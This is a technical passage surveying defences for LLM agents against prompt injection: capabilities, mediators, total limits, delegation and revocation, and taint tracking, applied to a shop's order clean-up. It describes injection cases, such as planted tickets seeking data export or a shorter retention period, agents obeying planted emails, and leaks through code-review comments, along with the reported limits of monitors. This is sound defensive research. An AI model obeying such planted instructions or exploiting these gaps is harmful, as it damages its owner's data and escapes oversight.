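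With wrapping, neither model leaked a secret. With plain text, Sonnet leaked in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11, mostly when the user asked for the secrets. Both models also succeeded at more of the legitimate tasks with wrapping. Sonnet's success rate was 99.2% with it and 83.3% without, and MiniMax's was 90.0% and 88.3%. Odersky and colleagues caution that Sonnet's 83.3% may be an artefact of the time and turn limits, and of its habit of stopping to warn the user about an injection.

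This is good evidence that the protection doesn't depend on how well a model resists persuasion. It is weaker evidence of how well TACIT itself withstands attack. The injections were attempts to get the model to reveal secrets, sometimes by supplying ready-made code, and didn't test the compiler or the library for flaws. Both are in the trusted computing base, and a modern compiler is a large program. TACIT also protects only the files that someone has marked as secret.

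Odersky and colleagues also measured whether writing Scala makes agents less capable. On simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, all three models did slightly better with Scala than with ordinary tool calls, by 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. At most 8% of the scripts needed correction after a compiler error, and the agents usually fixed those in one or two attempts. On 300 real software problems, MiniMax solved 41.7% with Scala and 43.3% with its usual tools, a difference of five problems that could easily be chance.

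These results are more encouraging than those of Mak and colleagues, who found that programs limited to typed tools did much worse on office work than a shell did. But the experiments measured different things. The customer-service agents never had a shell, and the scripts for the software problems could still start approved external commands. TACIT can't track what such a command does once it starts, so Odersky and colleagues also recommend a short list of safe commands and a sandbox. They don't claim that TACIT prevents wrong answers or leaks through timing, such as a script that runs longer when a secret begins with a certain letter.

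#### Running scripts for the shop

If the compiler runs inside the agent's microVM, a hijacked agent with a shell can bypass or replace it. The shop would have to compile and run scripts in a second sandbox that the agent can't control and that can connect only to the mediator. The compiler could then ensure that a clean-up script has no capability except the one for deleting archived orders.

That check doesn't cover which orders the script names or whether any of them is now disputed, so the mediator still has to check every deletion. If the script makes 12,400 separate calls, it also has the overhead of 12,400 crossings. It should instead send the order numbers in lists of up to 500. For a script this simple, the mediator's own checks provide most of the protection. Compiling the script first is more useful when it handles customers' private data, because the mediator can't track that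 data between calls.

### Limits on totals

Even if every request in a batch is valid, the batch may do harm because of its size. An agent that may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval could make 200 refunds of $49 each and pay out $9,800. An agent that looks up individual customers' addresses as part of its job could copy the shop's customer list by looking up every address. Tracking capabilities in types doesn't prevent this, because code that may issue a refund has the same type whether it runs once or 200 times.

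The mediator therefore needs limits on totals as well as on single requests. It should count the effect that matters, such as orders deleted or dollars refunded, rather than the number of requests, since one call to the older `delete_archived_orders(before)` can delete thousands of orders. The total has to cover all of an agent's requests over a period or a whole job, because an agent can always get around a per-batch limit by sending another batch.

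For the clean-up, the owner expects to remove about 12,400 orders, so the mediator could stop after that many deletions. This would limit the damage if a faulty rule made far more orders deletable. A limit of 5,000 deletions a day would give staff more time to notice a problem, but the 12,369 permitted deletions would then take three days. Both limits only restrict how many deletions can happen before someone intervenes, and neither identifies bad ones.

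The deletion count can have a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Suppose the agent has used 4,600 of its 5,000 allowed deletions and sends two batches of 300 at once. If the mediator checks both before updating the count, both pass because each appears to bring the total to 4,900, but together they bring it to 5,200. The mediator has to update the count in the same transaction as the deletions, so that if the database cancels the transaction, it restores the count too.

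Such limits have failed in Xenstore, a small database that Xen's guests share. In November 2022, the Xen Project disclosed in separate advisories that guests could create any number of entries by using transactions or by cooperating. Cooperation would also defeat the shop's limit if each agent had its own allowance of 5,000 deletions, because three agents together could delete 15,000 orders in a day. The limit should apply to the orders table as a whole, with each agent's allowance taken from it.

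## Issuing, narrowing and withdrawing authority

Besides checking every order and counting every deletion, a mediator must determine whether the agent may delete orders at all. It can identify the caller and look up its rights in the resource's access list, which records who may do what with that resource. Alternatively, it can check whether the caller holds a capability that carries the right to delete orders.

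The two methods give much the same result when a program acts only for itself, but they differ when it acts for someone else, as agents do.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

In 1988, Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, told a lightly altered true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler counted which language features people used and wrote the counts to a file there, STAT.
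2. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write any file in SYSX.
3. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of BILL, the billing file, which was in SYSX too.
4. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The user had no right to do that, but the compiler did, so the system allowed it.
5. The compiler wrote debugging output over the billing records.

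Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy. It had one set of rights from the user who ran it and another from its licence, and it had no way to specify which set applied to a request. Its licence was ambient authority, which applies to every request a program makes. The request contained only a file name, and the system checked whether any of the compiler's rights permitted it.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in SYSX, but some users might have good reason to write there. Refusing only BILL would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use, then found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last counted, the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

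In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT but for nothing else in SYSX. The user passes it a capability for the debugging file instead of a name. The compiler uses the first capability to write its counts and the second to write the debugging output. A user who can't write to BILL has no capability for that file to pass to the compiler, and typing the file's name doesn't give the compiler access.

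Hardy wanted capabilities to be the foundation of the whole system, because adding them to older mechanisms sometimes combined the drawbacks of both. He was also the senior architect at a company that built KeyKOS, a system designed this way. Most agents run on systems with ordinary user accounts, so designers who use capabilities have to combine them with account-based permissions.

#### What the rightful holder can still do

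Capabilities limit which resources a program can affect, but they don't prevent it from misusing resources it has legitimate access to. For example, a compiler with a capability for STAT can still fill STAT with nonsense.

This matters more for agents than for compilers. In Hardy's compiler, fixed code sent the debugging output through the user's capability every time. An agent's model chooses which right to use for each request, and text it has just read can influence that choice. Suppose the shop's agent holds a capability for deleting old archived orders, and a customer's ticket asks it to delete order 3120, which staff want to keep. The customer has no right to delete anything, but the request can still succeed if the agent uses its own. The agent is then a confused deputy within the limits of its capability, so those limits should be tight.

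### Capabilities in operating systems

Ordinary Unix already has something close to a capability. When a program opens a file, the kernel checks its permissions once, records the open file in a table and returns a number called a file descriptor. Each process has its own table, so one process can't use another's descriptor by guessing the number. According to UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy*, a process gets access to another's open file only by inheriting the descriptor or receiving it explicitly. In the slides' solution to Hardy's problem, the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited rights and passes the descriptor to the compiler.

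But a Unix program can also open any file that its user may open. Capsicum, part of the FreeBSD operating system since version 9.0, takes that ambient authority away. A program first opens what it needs and can reduce the rights on each descriptor, for example to reading only. It then enters capability mode, which neither it nor its child processes can leave. From then on it can't open files by their global names, though it can open files inside a directory for which it holds a suitable descriptor. Capsicum is good at narrowing rights but doesn't help much with withdrawing them. If a program passes on a descriptor and then closes its own, the receiver's copy still works.

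seL4, a small kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, uses capabilities for almost everything, including memory and messages between programs. The kernel keeps them in its own tables. A program can copy a capability and give the copy fewer rights, and the kernel records which capability came from which in a derivation tree. When a program revokes a capability, the kernel deletes everything derived from it, wherever the copies have gone, and leaves the original. For most kinds of object, however, the tree has only one level below the original, and a copy of a copy becomes its sibling. A program that receives a copy and passes on another therefore can't revoke just the one it passed on.

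Xen's grant tables let one guest share a single page of memory with another:

1. Guest A adds an entry to its grant table. The entry gives the page, the guest that may use it and whether that guest may write to it.
2. A sends the entry's number to guest B.
3. B gives the number to Xen and asks for access.
4. Xen checks that the entry names B, then maps the page into B's memory.

The number points to one page, much as a capability does, but Xen also checks who is calling, as with an access list, so another guest can't get access by guessing the number. A can withdraw the offer until B maps the page. After that, A can't withdraw it or safely reuse the page until B releases it. Xen can also copy the data from one guest to the other, which leaves no mapping to withdraw.

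### Withdrawing a right after someone has copied it

Redell (1974), in *Naming and Protection in Extendible Operating Systems*, explains why copying makes rights hard to withdraw. Suppose program A gives program B a capability for file X, and B passes a copy to program D. If A comes to trust B less, it can send B a weaker capability, but B can simply keep the stronger one as well. Redell examines several remedies:

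- The system could search for every copy and weaken it. Programs can move their copies during the search, so everything else would have to stop. (An exokernel can find the stored mappings to a page because it keeps them itself.)
- The system could forbid copying. B then couldn't even pass the capability to another program that it calls for help.
- The owner could give X a new identifier. This cancels every capability for X at once, including those of programs that should keep their access.
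- A could put a caretaker program in front of X to accept or refuse each request. Every access would then need an extra call, which is expensive if X is a piece of memory.

The more promising remedy is indirection. A creates a small link object, puts its capability for X inside, and gives B a capability for the link. B can use X through the link but can't take out the capability it contains. When A destroys the link, B's copies of the link capability still exist but no longer give access to X, while A keeps its own access.

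If B wants to lend X to D, it creates a second link that leads to the first. B can cut off D by destroying the second link, and A can cut off both by destroying the first. Anyone who passes on a right can therefore take it back, which ordinary seL4 capabilities don't allow. A must never reuse a link for a different purpose, because someone may still hold an old capability for it. Redell argued that the lowest layer of the system should handle revocation, partly because programs would otherwise have to know how many links lay between them and each file.

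The mediator that an agent must call is already a caretaker, so Redell's link can be a row in the mediator's table. Revoking access means changing that row.

### Keeping the login away from the agent

If the shop's agent logs in as the owner, it has the compiler's problem on a larger scale. The owner's login can read payment details, change prices and drop tables. Every request the agent makes carries those rights, even one prompted by a planted ticket. An access list doesn't help, because every request reaches the database under the owner's identity.

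*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) gives agents no login that can change live cloud systems. An agent proposes a change, such as opening one port in a firewall. A separate service reviews the proposal and signs a certificate that states the exact operation, target and parameters. The broker then carries out the change.

1. It checks the signature and compares the request with the certificate.
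2. It checks that the certificate is in date, unused and unrevoked.
3. It compares the target's current state with its state at the time of the review.
4. It obtains a temporary credential for that operation and target, and makes the change.
5. It signs a record of the outcome.

The credential lasts 60 seconds on Kubernetes, a system for running containers, and 15 minutes on Amazon's cloud, the shortest period Amazon's token service allows. Amazon's access rules can restrict a credential to one firewall but may not be able to restrict it to one port, so a proxy controlled by the broker checks details like the port. These controls protect the cloud systems only if those systems refuse changes from everyone else, except through separate emergency accounts.

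He and Yu revoke certificates with a global counter. Each certificate records the counter's value, and raising the counter cancels every outstanding certificate. Like Redell's new identifier, this is simple but blunt. The broker reads the counter every five seconds, and in tests it took up to 5.2 seconds after a change to start refusing certificates. Raising the counter doesn't cancel a credential the broker has already obtained.

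The broker added a median of 28 ms to a change on Kubernetes and 137 ms to one on Amazon's cloud, mostly to check the target's state and obtain the credential. It blocked all 9,000 invalid requests in nine test scenarios. Each scenario tested a check that the broker was built to make, so the result confirms that the checks work but is little evidence that the broker would block attacks He and Yu didn't anticipate.

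### Issuing a capability for each call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) issues a new capability for each tool call that its policy allows. The agent proposes a call and picks a purpose from a fixed list. A policy engine outside the model checks the proposal and issues a signed token that specifies the agent, session, action, resource, purpose, expiry time and maximum number of calls. A gateway checks the token before forwarding the call to the tool.

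In AgentCap's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and allows one transfer. To get one, the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance. The purpose an agent states in its request is weak protection, since a hijacked model can state whichever purpose gets approved. AgentCap also checks provenance, the record of where a value came from. If the payee's name appears only in untrusted text, such as a transaction note, the policy engine refuses the token. This check addresses misuse by a rightful holder. The token alone couldn't prevent that, because an agent that pays bills needs the right to send money.

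AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after each refused request or suspicious result. At the default settings, an agent loses its right to make changes after two such events and all its rights after three. The shop shouldn't copy this as is, because its agent will legitimately ask to delete 31 orders that turn out to have open disputes, and three refusals in a row would shut it down.

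Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another set of prompt-injection tests. The table shows the results with and without AgentCap, and its effect on tasks without attacks.

| Test set and model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Change in tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | −3.1 points |
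| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | −5.9 points |

Issuing a token took a median of 67 microseconds and verifying one took 80, which is negligible compared with a model's response time. Progent, which has a model write the policy for each task, completed 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with GPT-4o, compared with 74.9% for AgentCap. Progent's policies often blocked legitimate arguments that the model hadn't anticipated.

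The attacks that still worked against GPT-4o succeeded for three reasons. Some only had to produce a misleading written answer, which no check on tool calls can stop. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

These are strong results, but each comes from a single run. Suresh and Gao also wrote the policies by hand from the test sets' tools and ordinary tasks, though they finalized them before the runs. An organization whose agent often gets unfamiliar tasks would probably see more wrongful refusals. Such policies are also easy to get wrong. An automatic check of a customer-service policy found that no agent could ever obtain the capability to delete customers, because two of the conditions for obtaining it contradicted each other.

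### Passing rights to other agents

An agent may give part of its job to a helper agent, which then needs some of the first agent's rights. In AgentCap, the helper's token covers the same action and resource as the parent token. It can't have a larger budget or a later expiry time than the parent token, and the helper can pass the right on fewer times. The gateway checks the whole chain of tokens at each use.

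*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on this kind of delegation. Each capability specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data the holder may handle, the permitted operations and destinations, and how many further delegations are allowed. A child capability can narrow any of these limits but can't widen them. Revoking a capability also revokes all its descendants, as in Redell's chain of links.

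For example, one agent summarises a confidential contract and asks a second to format the summary. The contract contains a planted instruction to send certain clauses to an outside web address. The formatting agent may send text only to the user, so the monitor blocks the outside address even if the model follows the instruction. The first agent can't grant access to that address either, because its own capability doesn't include it.

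#### How well DelegateGuard worked

Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks by combining five office workflows, three places to plant an instruction and three kinds of violation (sending data outside, widening a right and using a revoked right). A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempted what the attacker wanted in 42 cases, and Llama-3.2-3B did so in 44. DelegateGuard blocked every attempt. The researchers note that it had to if its code was correct, because each attempt directly broke a rule.

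In a second, more informative experiment, Qwen agents exchanged messages over several turns and could retry after a refusal. DelegateGuard reduced the number of attacked runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9. With DelegateGuard, the agents also completed all 45 ordinary tasks, and each check took one or two microseconds.

All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent had to post a comment that outsiders could read. An agent allowed to post there can also post a secret. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any monitor that ignores the content and amount of what an agent sends, since such a monitor can't distinguish a useful comment from a leaked secret. When they tried a filter that blocked any message containing the secret, it stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks involved sending the same data to people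 entitled to it.

A fixed list of permitted destinations leaked no more than DelegateGuard in one set of 26 attacks. In ten further cases, the list allowed actions that DelegateGuard refused. In five of these, an agent tried to act after someone had cancelled its job, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

The first capability in the chain matters most because the narrower ones are derived from it. When Tran-Truong and colleagues made it too broad by adding a single outside address for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, even though every narrower capability had been derived correctly.

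#### Rights that come back

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) covers agents that save their state and resume later. If the saved state includes capabilities, restoring it could revive a right that the owner has since withdrawn. Agent libOS therefore restores only the saved rights that are still valid. It also treats human approval as an extra condition, so clicking "allow" can't give an agent a capability it lacks. This reduces the damage from a hasty click, but someone has to issue a new capability when the agent legitimately needs one.

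### The Model Context Protocol's rules

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for connecting agents to tool servers. MCP's *Authorization* (2026), from the July 2026 revision, makes authorization optional. Servers reached over the web should follow the specification's rules if they support authorization. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment, where an agent with a shell may be able to read them.

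The web rules use a subset of OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving one program limited access to a user's account on another.

1. The client, which is the software that runs the agent, sends a request without a token.
2. The tool server refuses it and tells the client where to get a token. It should also name the scopes the request needs, such as `files:read`.
3. The user approves access in a browser, and an authorization server issues the token.
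4. The client sends the token with every later request.

When the client requests a token, it must name the tool server that will receive the token. That server must check that the token was issued for it, reject any other token, and not pass tokens on. Otherwise, it could become a confused deputy by forwarding a user's token to another service.

If a token doesn't cover a request, the server should list the missing scopes, and the client can then ask for a token that includes them. The client should request its earlier scopes again along with the new ones, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the protocol, explains that long jobs may need further privileges as new information comes in. Adding scopes this way is convenient, but it lets an agent's authority grow during a job, whereas a delegated capability can only be narrowed.

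The tokens are also bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has a copy. Redell pointed out that in a kernel-based system, sending the bits of a capability doesn't send the capability. With a bearer token it does, so an agent that prints its token into a public ticket gives its rights to anyone who reads the ticket. The rules reduce this risk by requiring the client's software to send the token in a header, so the model never needs to see it.

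A scope such as `orders:delete` doesn't limit which orders the agent deletes, how many, or on whose suggestion. MCP doesn't standardise such limits, as Suresh and Gao note of an earlier revision. The shop can use MCP to connect its agent to the mediator, but the mediator needs its own, narrower capabilities.

### The clean-up agent's capability

The agent gets separate capabilities for reading tickets, archiving old orders and deleting archived ones. The first column below shows the deletion capability, C1. The agent requests a narrower capability, C2, from the mediator so that a helper can deal with the oldest orders.

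| | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | Clean-up agent | Helper agent |
| Parent | None, issued by the owner | C1 |
| Request | `delete_archived_order` | `delete_archived_order` |
| Resource | Rows of `deletable_orders` placed before 7 October 2019 | Rows of `deletable_orders` placed before 1 January 2016 |
| Budget | 12,400 orders | 3,000 orders, taken from C1 |
| Expires | 18:00 today | 15:00 today |
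| May delegate | Once | No |

Both capabilities are rows in the mediator's table, and the agents receive only the labels. The mediator checks that each request comes from the capability's holder, so a label that leaks into a ticket is useless to anyone else who reads it. The helper needs its own microVM because, if the two agents shared one, the mediator couldn't distinguish their requests and the helper could use C1.

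As with the daily limit on deletions, the agents must share one total. The mediator therefore subtracts the helper's 3,000 from C1 when it creates C2, which leaves the agent 9,400. Even if one agent broke out, took over the host and used both capabilities, it could delete no more orders than C1 originally allowed.

#### Revoking it halfway

At 14:10, after the two agents have deleted 6,000 orders, a staff member notices that the archive's monthly totals look wrong. The owner revokes C1.

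1. The mediator marks C1 as revoked. It doesn't have to find the helper or change C2.
2. The helper sends its next list of 500 orders. The mediator looks up C2, follows it to C1 and refuses the list.
3. The agent's own next request fails for the same reason. The mediator reports that the owner has revoked the capability, so a cooperative agent can stop and report how far it got.

A batch may already be running when the owner revokes C1, so the mediator should check C2 and C1 inside the transaction that deletes the orders and keep both rows locked until that transaction finishes. If the revocation comes first, the mediator deletes nothing from that batch; otherwise, the revocation waits for the batch to finish. Either way, the mediator starts no deletions under C1 after the owner sees the revocation confirmed.

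If the totals turn out to be right, the owner should issue a new capability and leave C1 revoked, following Redell's rule against reusing a link. Reviving C1 would also revive C2, so a helper that had been idle since 14:10 could start deleting again without anyone deciding that it should.

Revocation prevents the remaining 6,369 permitted deletions but doesn't restore the 6,000 orders already deleted. Staff can copy those orders back from the archive if it is sound. If the totals are wrong because the archiving code dropped a field before the comparison with the originals, the owner will need a database backup made before the job began.

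## Writing rules for a task stated in ordinary language

Capability C1 covers only orders placed before 7 October 2019 because somebody turned the owner's request into that limit. Xen doesn't require this step. It lets a guest map only its own or shared memory, and the same rule works for every guest, whatever its purpose, because it protects the other guests. A guest can therefore erase all its own data without breaking any rule.

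An agent acts for its owner with rights the owner gave it, so the owner suffers most of any harm it does. All the shop's orders have the same owner, so only the task distinguishes the deletion the owner wants from one that would ruin the shop.

A phone app's developer builds it for a fixed purpose and chooses the permissions it needs, and other people can check that choice against the code. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no such developer or fixed program, only a sentence from the user. If the user writes "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done", the agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else on the site. Nobody can write that rule until the user types the request. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the rule has to change, and by then the agent may have read planted text. Clearing the agent's context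 before changing the rule would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

The shop has avoided this problem so far because its programmer built the seven-year limit into the tools and the view. Suppose the owner now wants to use the same tools for other clean-ups, including some that remove orders only a year old. The programmer replaces the fixed limit with an age included in each request, as in `delete_archived_orders(years)`. The mediator still requires an exact archived copy and no open dispute. The programmer also adds a tool to the mediator for other jobs, `export_orders(address)`, which emails order records to someone such as the shop's accountant.

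An outsider submits two tickets through the website. The outsider writes in ticket 880 that the clean-up includes sending a copy of all orders to an outside address, and in ticket 881 that the shop now keeps orders for one year instead of seven.

### Who writes the rules

An administrator who writes rules in advance has to guess what future tasks will need. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested two fixed sets of rules on an agent with file and email tools. Without any rules, the agent completed an average of 14.0 out of 20 tasks. Rules that blocked every change reduced this to zero, since every task involved writing something. Rules that blocked only deletion allowed an average of 12.2, but didn't stop the agent from obeying a planted email.

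The user knows the task better than an administrator does. But few users will write rules for every request, and people who have to confirm each action get tired of checking. Requests also leave out details, as when a user asks an agent to "clear out the old orders" without saying how old.

A language model can draft the rules from the request in seconds and fit them to the task. If it reads the tickets first, however, the outsider can influence both the rules and the agent. The model should therefore draft the rules before it sees any untrusted material.

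#### Conseca

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, gives the drafting model the request, the tools' documentation and any context the developer has marked as trusted. In their prototype, the trusted context included email addresses and file names, but not the contents of emails or files. For each tool, the model writes rules for whether the agent may use it and what form the arguments must take, and explains why. Ordinary code then checks every call against these rules, so text planted in an email or file can't override them.

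For example, given a request to answer urgent work emails, the draft allowed the user, Alice, to send email only to addresses at her company and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It didn't allow the agent to delete any email.

The agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks with Conseca, about as many as with the permissive fixed rules. Without rules, the agent followed the planted email's instruction to forward messages about security vulnerabilities, even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one in which the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested. The test was small and used one kind of injection, but it shows why the same action needs different rules for different requests.

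Conseca has two basic limits. The quality of the rules depends on how well the model understands what the user wants, and a model that sees only trusted material can't foresee steps that depend on untrusted material. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a manager's email says, the model has to write the rules without having read the email. Treating more of the context as trusted helps, but even a file name or an email address can contain an instruction.

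#### Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the rules change during the job. Its policies are lists of rules that allow or forbid tool calls depending on their arguments. It blocks any call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it.

1. A model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether that call might justify a change. It doesn't see the result at this stage, so planted text can't affect the decision.
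3. If a change might be justified, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the new policy with the old one for all possible arguments.
5. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval.

Progent automatically accepts a new policy only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one would allow. A policy that would allow any additional call needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement.

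In the shop, the first policy would let the agent read tickets, archive orders and delete archived ones. It wouldn't include `export_orders`, because the owner's request doesn't require an export. If ticket 880 leads the agent to try one, Progent refuses the call. If the ticket also leads the drafting model to propose adding the export tool, the solver finds that the new policy allows more than the old one and holds it for approval.

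An administrator can also put fixed rules above the drafted ones. The shop should do this for limits that apply to every job, such as never deleting a disputed order, so that no draft can remove them.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile tool results may lead Progent's updates to relax the restrictions. The solver detects every such update, but someone has to reject it. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

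In those tests, which used GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. It still reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The solver's guarantee therefore contributed nothing to the low figure, which shows mainly that the model drafted good policies. Without any updates, the first policy reduced the share to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

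Progent doesn't address attacks that stay within the policy or that only change the agent's written answer. If the drafting model allows `delete_archived_orders` without restricting the age to a set value, the policy won't block ticket 881.

### Fixing where each argument may come from

Ticket 881 is harder to stop than ticket 880 because the agent is supposed to call `delete_archived_orders`. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking. The attacker changes an argument, such as the account that receives a payment, but not the choice of tool.

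Before the job starts, ToolFence has a model write a capability for each call the task needs. The model sees only the request and tool descriptions that someone has vetted. It gives every argument one of these bindings:

- **Pinned:** the value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
- **Derived:** the value must appear in the output that a named tool has produced during this session, in a field that the binding specifies.
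- **Free:** the agent may choose the value.

A capability also limits how many times the agent may use it and at what stage of the job. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary code checks all of this and reserves one use in the same step. If no capability covers the call, a separate model reviews the call and may add a capability for it. Text from a tool can supply the value of a derived argument, but can't create a capability.

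In the shop, the owner's request specifies seven years, so ToolFence pins `years` to 7. If ticket 881 gets the agent to propose `delete_archived_orders(1)`, ToolFence refuses the call because the value doesn't match the request, even though the tool is permitted and 1 is a valid age. A Progent rule that fixed the argument at 7 would also refuse the call.

Suppose the owner instead writes, "Delete the orders that are past the retention period in the staff notes." The request contains no number to pin, so the agent has to read it from the staff notes, which are in the same system as customers' tickets. If both come from one tool, `read_tickets`, then 7 and 1 both appear in its output, and a derived binding may accept either. The shop needs a separate tool, `read_staff_notes`, that returns only what staff have written while logged in, so that the binding can name that tool. Nothing is wrong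 with the number 1 itself, so the mediator can reject it only because of where it came from.

When Li and colleagues removed the bindings, the share of successful attacks on ASB, another set of attacks on agents, rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the ability to add missing capabilities hardly changed the attacks' success rate, but it reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%. A model's first draft evidently leaves out many legitimate steps.

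In another test, ToolFence wrongly allowed five calls, all in one banking task. The user's request contained the attacker's account number, described as a new landlord's. If the shop's owner pastes a customer's message into a request, ToolFence will likewise treat the customer's words as the owner's.

### Following a value through the job

A derived binding checks that a value appears in the right place, but not how the agent arrived at it. If the staff note field reads "keep for 7 years, review every 1 year", a check for matching text could accept a 1 that the agent took from ticket 881. Some systems instead use taint tracking, which attaches a label to each value and carries the label along as the program uses the value.

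#### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, uses two models. The planner sees only the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return answers to the program. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and keeps track of the labels. For the shop, the program might look like this:

```python
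note = read_staff_notes("retention")
years = ask_quarantined("How many years do we keep orders?", note)
archive_orders(years)
delete_archived_orders(years)
```

The interpreter labels `note` as coming from the staff notes. The model computes `years` from `note`, so `years` gets the same label. If the program had also given the model the customers' tickets, `years` would carry both labels. Before each call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against the policy, which here could require that `years` depend only on the owner's request and the staff notes.

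Ticket 881 can't change the program, because the planner never reads tickets. If the quarantined model is given the ticket, `years` gets the ticket's label, and the interpreter stops the deletion. This happens even if the model ignores the ticket and correctly answers 7, because the label covers anything that could have influenced the value, whether or not it did. This kind of tracking therefore blocks some correct calls.

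*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python makes such programs hard to analyse in advance, partly because values can change type and programs can inspect themselves. A stricter language would allow firmer guarantees. TACIT restricts what its Scala scripts may contain for the same reason.

#### FIDES

FIDES, from *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), labels data by how trustworthy and how secret it is. A policy can then block a tool call if untrusted text influenced the decision to make it, or if it would send secret data to the wrong place.

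If the label covers everything the agent has read, one customer's ticket makes the whole context untrusted, and every important call after that fails. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding selected information from the planner. Someone has to label the data sources before the agent starts, and a mistake in those labels undermines every later check. Its designers report that FIDES completes somewhat fewer AgentDojo tasks than unprotected agents.

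#### When a ticket decides between two safe values

Labels on data can miss a simpler route. Suppose the planner writes this:

```python
if ask_quarantined("Has the retention period changed?", tickets):
    delete_archived_orders(1)
else:
    delete_archived_orders(7)
```

Both numbers come from the planner's own code, so both have trusted labels, but which one the program uses depends on the tickets. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that such a program can leak private data even though every message passes the label check. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values with the conditions that led to them, which should prevent such leaks, but Dongol hasn't yet tested it.

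*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this influence as the main thing to track. "Authority laundering" occurs when text that should serve only as evidence ends up choosing, approving or triggering an action. For example, an agent can use a log from an automated test to identify a broken file, but the log shouldn't determine which tool the agent uses or mark a change as approved.

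Under this system, called CXI, untrusted text can fill an important field only through a typed release, in which trusted code checks one narrow value, such as a file path, and releases it for one field. The path from the log could then go into the field for the file to edit, but not into the field for a command. CXI also checks whether the action should happen at all, since planted text could make an agent repeat a correct payment. For content that the receiving program will interpret, such as SQL, it requires authorization for the exact effect. All these permissions must refer to the same action, so an attacker can't combine permissions from different actions.

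In 400 coding episodes, Santos-Grueiro observed no unauthorized action, and the agents safely completed 231 tasks, or 58%. CXI does not guarantee that an authorized action is a good one. For example, if the shop used a typed release that accepted any whole number from 1 to 10, it would accept the retention period of 1 from ticket 881. The shop shouldn't release retention periods from customers' tickets at all.

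### How well the rules work in tests

Li and colleagues compared a dozen defences on AgentDojo and on AgentLAB, a newer set of attacks that spread planted text over many steps of a long job. The table shows their results for the model Qwen3-max. The tool filter has a model choose a list of tools before the agent starts, but does not limit their arguments.

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentLAB: attacks that succeeded | AgentLAB: tasks completed under attack |
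|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 55.2% | 76.3% | 35.1% |
| Tool filter | 1.5% | 48.3% | 46.2% | 40.4% | 34.1% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 43.1% | 45.2% | 35.2% | 32.3% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 50.3% |

On AgentDojo, CaMeL and ToolFence both stopped every attack, but CaMeL prevented the agent from completing about a third of its ordinary tasks. In a sample of 200 runs, the average time was 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL.

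All of them did much worse on AgentLAB, where the attacker's records made a harmful action look like a necessary step in the job. ToolFence's reviewing model sometimes approved capabilities that were too broad in those tests. Rules drafted from a request help less when the attacker can change what the job appears to require.

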